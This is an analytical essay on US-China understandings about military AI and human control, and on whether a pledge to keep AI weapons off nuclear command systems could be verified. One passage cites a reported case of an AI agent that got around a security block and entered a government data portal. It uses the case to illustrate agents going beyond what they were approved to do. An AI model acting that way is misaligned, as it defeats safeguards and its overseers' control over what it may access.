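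Xi's reported call for human control is consistent with Bessent's account, but it is a general remark about AI and does not confirm any rule about military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in late November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Shenzhen understanding rests on a television interview with a finance minister, so until Beijing and the Pentagon describe it in the same terms, it deserves less weight than the Lima commitment, which both governments described in writing.

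It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November happened as a separate meeting of officials. In September Bessent said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months. When asked in October about the date and level of the talks, China's foreign ministry referred the question to "the competent authorities", according to Beijing Daily's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (2026). On November 24, a caption in Abiri's op-ed for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as set for November. In his reported remarks after the summit, Bessent discussed what the two presidents agreed and did not mention a session of the new dialogue. The presidents may have taken up the dialogue's agenda themselves, or the officials may have met without announcing it.

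Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters reports that a set of import duty cuts and the future of the trade truce are still unresolved ahead of that meeting, and mentions no plans for AI.

### How the statements differ from the off-limits pledge

The table sets the three official agreements beside the proposal.

| Agreement or proposal | Act restricted | What the limit falls on | Conventional and cyber weapons | Checking |
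|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Letting AI make the decision to use nuclear weapons | Who decides | No, apart from a general call for prudence in military AI | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | None; the two sides will talk and send warnings | Neither | No weapons mentioned | None, though warnings could supply some information |
| Shenzhen, November 2026, in Bessent's account | Launching a major military operation with no human involved | Who decides | Apparently both, if the operation is "major" | None announced |
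| Off-limits pledge (unofficial) | Aiming AI-enabled weapons at NC3 or critical civilian infrastructure | What is attacked | Both | None worked out |

Suppose a general proposes during a crisis to disable a rival's missile-warning network for six hours. An AI agent has already mapped the network, found a flaw in the software that relays radar data, and written code to exploit it. The general and the military's lawyers review the plan, and the president approves it. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon, so the Lima statement does not apply. A person ordered the operation, so it meets the Shenzhen condition. But the operation uses AI to disable part of the rival's NC3, which the nuclear half of the off-limits pledge would forbid.

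People on the receiving side also remain in charge of nuclear weapons, as the Lima statement requires, but their screens are blank and they have to guess whether missiles are on the way. Human control of the decision does not protect the information needed to make it, and protecting that information is much of the reason for putting NC3 off-limits.

The broadest of Bessent's three versions might prohibit this attack, depending on what the agent does after the president approves it. Chen describes a civilian case from June 2026, in which an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data ran into a security block, got around it, and entered a government institute's data portal. An agent in a warning network could likewise meet an obstacle and move into a neighboring system that nobody had discussed with the president. Someone would have to approve that move too if a human must be involved in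 "any" military decision that AI makes, but the original approval would be enough under a rule that covers only the launch.

In the converse case, an AI system defending a coast detects a group of approaching warships, classifies them as hostile and sinks four of them before any officer has made a decision. The ships are plainly military and have no nuclear role, so the off-limits pledge permits the attack. The Shenzhen understanding forbids it, assuming that sinking four warships counts as major. If the system had fired a nuclear weapon at the same ships without a human decision, it would also have broken the Lima statement, but still not the off-limits pledge. An agreement on targets alone would therefore not prevent an AI system from launching a nuclear weapon on its own, which is what most people fear first when they think about AI and nuclear weapons.

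A small attack can fall outside both official statements. An autonomous drone that destroys one remote radar may not amount to a "major military operation", and it involves no decision to use nuclear weapons. In a nuclear crisis, losing that radar could matter more than losing four ships. The pledge would cover the attack because it restricts what can be hit, regardless of the operation's size.

Human control does have an advantage when the danger is error. In Chen's retelling of a September 2026 CNN story, an American force patrolling international waters had prepared to board a merchant ship after an intelligence report identified it as carrying nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer rechecked the report and found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. No list of off-limits targets would have stopped that boarding. The analyst was also human and had been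 involved from the start, but the mistake was caught because a second person had the time and authority to doubt the first. Neither official statement requires a second person.

Governments probably find it easier to make promises about who decides than about which targets are off-limits. A military that already requires a commander's approval for large operations gives up little by promising to keep doing so. Early in 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy to build an "AI-first" force, which is compatible with a rule requiring human involvement. A rule against using AI on a rival's warning network, however, would remove an option from actual war plans.

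### Did the dialogue influence the 2024 statement?

Brookings scholars have claimed that the dialogue with Tsinghua laid the groundwork for the Lima statement. Some evidence supports this claim, since the dialogue's scenarios had covered AI and nuclear use, and Brookings scholars had proposed a rule much like the one Biden and Xi announced.

But the US government did not need Track II experts to persuade it. It had already committed to human control over nuclear use, both in its own posture review and in a 2022 statement with Britain and France. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement.

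Any influence that mattered would therefore have been on Beijing, which was reluctant for much of 2024. In July it suspended arms control talks with Washington because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. In September, about 60 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul endorsed a document that called for human control over nuclear weapons use, but China declined. Two months later, Xi accepted a similar principle in Lima.

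The dialogue may have helped with that change by making the idea familiar to Chinese experts who advise the government and by showing them that Americans were not using the subject as a trap. But other explanations also fit the timing. Months of official American pressure could explain the change just as well, and so could a wish on both sides to have something to announce at Biden's last meeting with Xi. Beijing may also have found it easier to make the promise bilaterally, as one of two equal powers, than to sign a text that others had drafted in Seoul.

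Edelman's account of Track II talks supports a modest version of the claim. Edelman said such talks never have better access than official ones, and at best they can contribute better ideas than governments would otherwise have. The talks rely on mutual interest rather than trust, and the wider political relationship, which participants do not control, can limit them.

Such talks are useful because they are deniable, but this also makes their influence hard to prove. An official who borrows an idea from the dialogue has no reason to say so, and a Chinese official may have good reason not to. Stronger evidence would be an internal paper or a negotiator's memoir that traced the Lima wording to a particular session. Without such evidence, the claim that the dialogue "laid the groundwork" is plausible if it means that the dialogue helped make the idea familiar in Beijing, but unproven if it means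 that the statement would not have happened otherwise.

Allen's 2020 list of subjects began with off-limits targets and also included human oversight. Two American presidents have since reached understandings with Xi on human oversight, but off-limits targets appear in none of the official statements.

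## Whether a breach could be detected

Before accusing a rival of breaking the off-limits pledge, a government would need to establish that an attack hit a protected target, that the rival carried it out, that the weapon relied on AI, and that the attacker meant to hit that target. After a missile or drone strike, outsiders can usually confirm the damage and often work out who was responsible. After a cyberattack, they may be unable to do either. The use of AI is hard to detect in both cases, and intent may be unclear even to the attacker's own government.

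### The four facts

A missile that destroys a warning radar leaves wreckage that commercial satellites can photograph, but a cyberattack may leave only a system that has stopped working, and its owner has to find out why. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, cites two cases at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The Stuxnet virus of 2010 damaged centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings, so they had little reason to suspect sabotage. In 2021, an explosion and a suspected cyberattack blacked out the site.

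The owner of a damaged network may also prefer to keep quiet, because announcing that malicious software had blinded part of its NC3 would show its rivals that the method worked. If the pledge also covered software planted in a power grid for later use, a breach could last for years without causing any damage for outsiders to notice.

Early-warning satellites can detect the heat of a ballistic missile launch, which usually reveals where the missile came from. A drone is harder to trace because it can fly low from a truck, a ship or a third country. Wreckage is better evidence of who built a weapon than of who launched it. When drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi oil facilities in September 2019, Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack, the United States blamed Iran, and Iran denied it.

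Cyber attackers can hide their identity by working through computers in other countries and using criminals' tools. Intelligence agencies sometimes still identify them with confidence, but often from sources they cannot reveal. A government may therefore know enough to retaliate but be unable to persuade others that it has identified the attacker.

The use of AI leaves even less evidence. A drone that recognizes a radar by itself can cause the same damage as one a pilot controls. Investigators might find a chip in the wreckage that can run image-recognition software, but commercial drones carry such chips too. If the drone kept flying after jamming cut its radio link, AI may have guided it, or it may have followed coordinates stored before takeoff. If AI software at a headquarters picked the coordinates for an ordinary missile, nothing in the missile would show it.

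In a cyberattack, thousands of intrusions in an hour suggest automation, but older automated tools can also work at that speed. The company that runs the AI model may have the best evidence. Anthropic could report on a 2025 espionage campaign because the intruders had used its models. If a military ran its own model on its own servers, no outside company would have such a record.

In a reply to Sisson, Sun Chenghao suggests keeping detailed logs of AI errors, such as a drone misidentifying a target, and sorting them by type and impact. A government could use these logs to support a claim that a strike was an accident, but its rival would have to trust that they were complete, because the government would hold them itself.

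### Why inspections would expose secrets

In the same collection, Colin Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem". Military and civilian networks are likely to contain the same AI software, including software that can serve as an offensive cyber tool. Observers can also hardly tell a military drone or satellite that uses AI from one that doesn't.

Kahl appeals to research on past arms control for dual-use technology. The argument closely matches Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. The study assesses how easily an observer can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and industry rely on it. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, a close inspection reveals a great deal about other things.

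Warships were easy to tell from cargo ships, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not need inspections. Civilian and military nuclear plants look alike, but nuclear technology has few uses, so states could admit inspectors without exposing the rest of their forces. But in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, and that inspections might disclose too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of weapons that are hard to identify and inspections that reveal too much a "dead zone", and they expect military AI to fall into it.

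To decide whether a drone uses AI to choose its targets, an inspector would need to examine its software and probably its test results. These would also show which objects the drone can recognize, from how far away, and what camouflage fools it. If the owner's other aircraft run the same software, one inspection would reveal this about all of them.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting behavior instead of possession and watching for the effects. The 1925 Geneva Protocol took this approach to chemical and biological weapons by restricting their use on the battlefield, where others could see it. But with this approach, states can respond only after the damage is done.

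The off-limits pledge has the advantage of restricting behavior. But because it covers only "AI-enabled" weapons, proving a breach also requires establishing that the weapon used AI. A pledge that banned all attacks on NC3, whether or not they used AI, would leave three facts to establish instead of four.

Software inside the weapons could not make up for the lack of inspections. If both countries programmed their missiles not to strike protected sites, either could remove the block with an update after an inspection and restore it before the next one. Building a missile silo, by contrast, takes months of work that satellites can see. A software block would help prevent mistakes by a government that wanted to keep its promise, but it could not show a rival that the promise would hold in a war.

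Recent work on verifying limits on AI mostly supports this caution. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) examines a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs, which produce advanced models. These runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of power at sites that outsiders can find, and cryptographic methods might make it possible to confirm what work the chips had done. Daley cites a method that measured and reduced the leakage of secrets in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven against a hostile state. Even a successful scheme would show only that a rival had trained a powerful model, not what the rival meant to attack with it. Training a drone's targeting software may also take too little computing to count as a large run.

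Daley also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Software that detects a hidden training run from power and network data may also reveal a laboratory's schedule. The inspected country then offers less access, its rival has more doubts, and the rival's domestic critics demand more.

Governments decide partly on political grounds how much doubt to accept. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection. By the same logic, an off-limits agreement might begin by banning physical strikes on large fixed sites and leave cyberattacks for later.

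### The problem of the list

A rival has to know which NC3 sites to spare, but listing them also reveals where they are. That matters little for large warning radars, but a backup command post or a buried cable may survive only because the rival doesn't know about it. Leaving such sites off the list is also risky, since the rival could treat anything unlisted as a permitted target.

Cyber weapons make the problem worse. Map coordinates are of little use for identifying targets in a network, so a useful list would have to identify the networks themselves and perhaps the equipment on them. That would come close to a guide for breaking in. The problem is smaller for the infrastructure half of the pledge, because most dams and hospitals are on public maps.

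India and Pakistan have partly worked around this problem. Under an agreement signed on December 31, 1988, each refrains from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations. The text, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material. Every January 1, the two countries exchange the latitude and longitude of their sites. The agreement was ratified on January 27, 1991, according to a minister's answer in the Lok Sabha's *Indo-Pak Agreement on Nuclear Installations* (2003), and the first exchange followed in 1992. The January 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row, according to a press report, *India, Pak exchange list of nuke sites*.

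Mehmood shows that the lists contain little information. Each country chooses what to include. The 1999 lists, the only public ones, give degrees and minutes but no seconds. By Mehmood's estimate, a listed site could therefore lie anywhere within a circle three to six kilometers in radius, an area of up to about 113 square kilometers. For some sensitive sites, the two countries give the coordinates of a nearby town instead. The agreement does not provide for inspections, and India resisted even a clause on regular contacts because it feared the clause would lead to inspections.

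Fear of retaliation helped make the agreement between India and Pakistan possible. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan worried that India would do the same to its enrichment plant. In 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond to such an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. The agreement forbids damage by any means, so neither side has to prove what kind of weapon the other used.

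Critics quoted by Mehmood consider the agreement symbolic and credit nuclear deterrence with preventing attacks. Neither country has carried out a confirmed attack on the other's nuclear sites, but that might have been true without the agreement. Mehmood replies that a commander can no longer treat these sites as ordinary targets and would need political permission to strike them, which gives diplomats more time. Mehmood also presumes that both militaries load the sites' coordinates into their weapons as places not to strike, but their war plans are secret.

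The United States and China can also retaliate against each other, but the other conditions fit them less well. The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan protects places that contain nuclear material, which a command post or warning radar normally does not. India's 2025 strike on Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centers, therefore did not obviously break it. An approximate location on a map is enough for a missile planner to avoid a site, but not for an AI agent moving through a network.

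The precedent for protecting civilian infrastructure is discouraging. India proposed adding population centers and economic targets to the off-limits list in 1994 and again in 1998, and Pakistan refused both times. Pakistan had weaker conventional forces and relied partly on the threat to such targets to deter an Indian attack. In 1994 it asked India to prove its good intentions by moving troops, missiles and long-range artillery away from Pakistan's cities. If Washington or Beijing expected to lose a conventional war over Taiwan, it too might want to remain able to threaten its rival's power grid.

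In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", chiefly monitoring satellites. They needed no list of protected targets because both could track satellites in orbit. A satellite's owner would probably notice if it stopped working, and only one other country was likely to have disabled it. Each side also needed its own satellites to check that the other was respecting the missile limits.

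Even when harm is detected, its cause could be hard to determine. In late 1975, intense infrared light from Soviet territory dazzled American warning satellites, and journalists suspected a laser. The Pentagon concluded that the light came from burning gas pipelines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had provided for a standing commission where the two governments could privately raise questions about compliance.

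Large warning radars resemble those satellites, since a rival can find them without a list and their owner would notice an attack. A power company's network is different because criminals and other states attack such networks too. The US and China also have no treaty limiting missiles, which would give each country a reason to protect the sensors used to monitor compliance. Their shared interest in protecting sensors would have to come from fear that a blinded rival might launch by mistake.

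### What could support an unverified pledge

Sun hopes red lines on military AI could work like taboos, without inspectors. A taboo still depends on people recognizing a violation. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but most people would never learn whether AI had guided a drone. They would recognize an attack on a hospital or a nuclear warning radar, so a taboo on hitting those targets would be more likely to hold than one that depended on the weapon's software.

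Retaliation needs less proof than a public accusation does, because only the victim has to be convinced. The threat of retaliation is credible against an open missile strike but weaker against an ambiguous cyberattack, where a government might punish the wrong country or retaliate for an accident. Either mistake could start the escalation that the pledge was meant to prevent.

Kahl's smaller steps would reduce some of that danger, though none would prove a breach. The two countries could exchange their methods for testing military AI and documents about the process, but not the code, which would make it easier to judge a claim that a weapon had malfunctioned. Advance notice of drone swarm exercises would make the exercises less likely to look like preparations for an attack. The countries could also agree on types of incident and define intentional and accidental disruption, so that officials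 could describe what had happened in the same terms. Kahl also wants ways to authenticate official messages, since someone could use a faked voice to deceive officials during a crisis call.

The new incident channel could help establish the facts if the two governments limited its purpose. In the report by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian proposes using such a channel to ask whether an anomaly is real, local, degraded, faked or spreading, and leaving blame for later. Officials would quickly exchange the time of the incident, the sector affected, any signs of fakery, their confidence about who was responsible, and the steps taken to contain it. An attacker could lie in reply, but a government that had not attacked could quickly say so and offer details for the other side to check.

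In the same report, Dong Ting values the Cold War hotline because it gave leaders hours before they made irreversible decisions. During the Cuban missile crisis, before the hotline existed, one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode.

A channel is useful only if the other side answers. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular meetings with a narrow scope, modeled partly on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. Those talks began in 1998, but Beijing suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. A channel that closes during a quarrel over Taiwan would be unavailable when the two countries were most likely to need it.

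Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue and channel announced in September as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they have no means of verification or enforcement. If the governments attached an off-limits pledge to these arrangements, each would have to rely on its own intelligence to detect a breach and its own threats to deter one.
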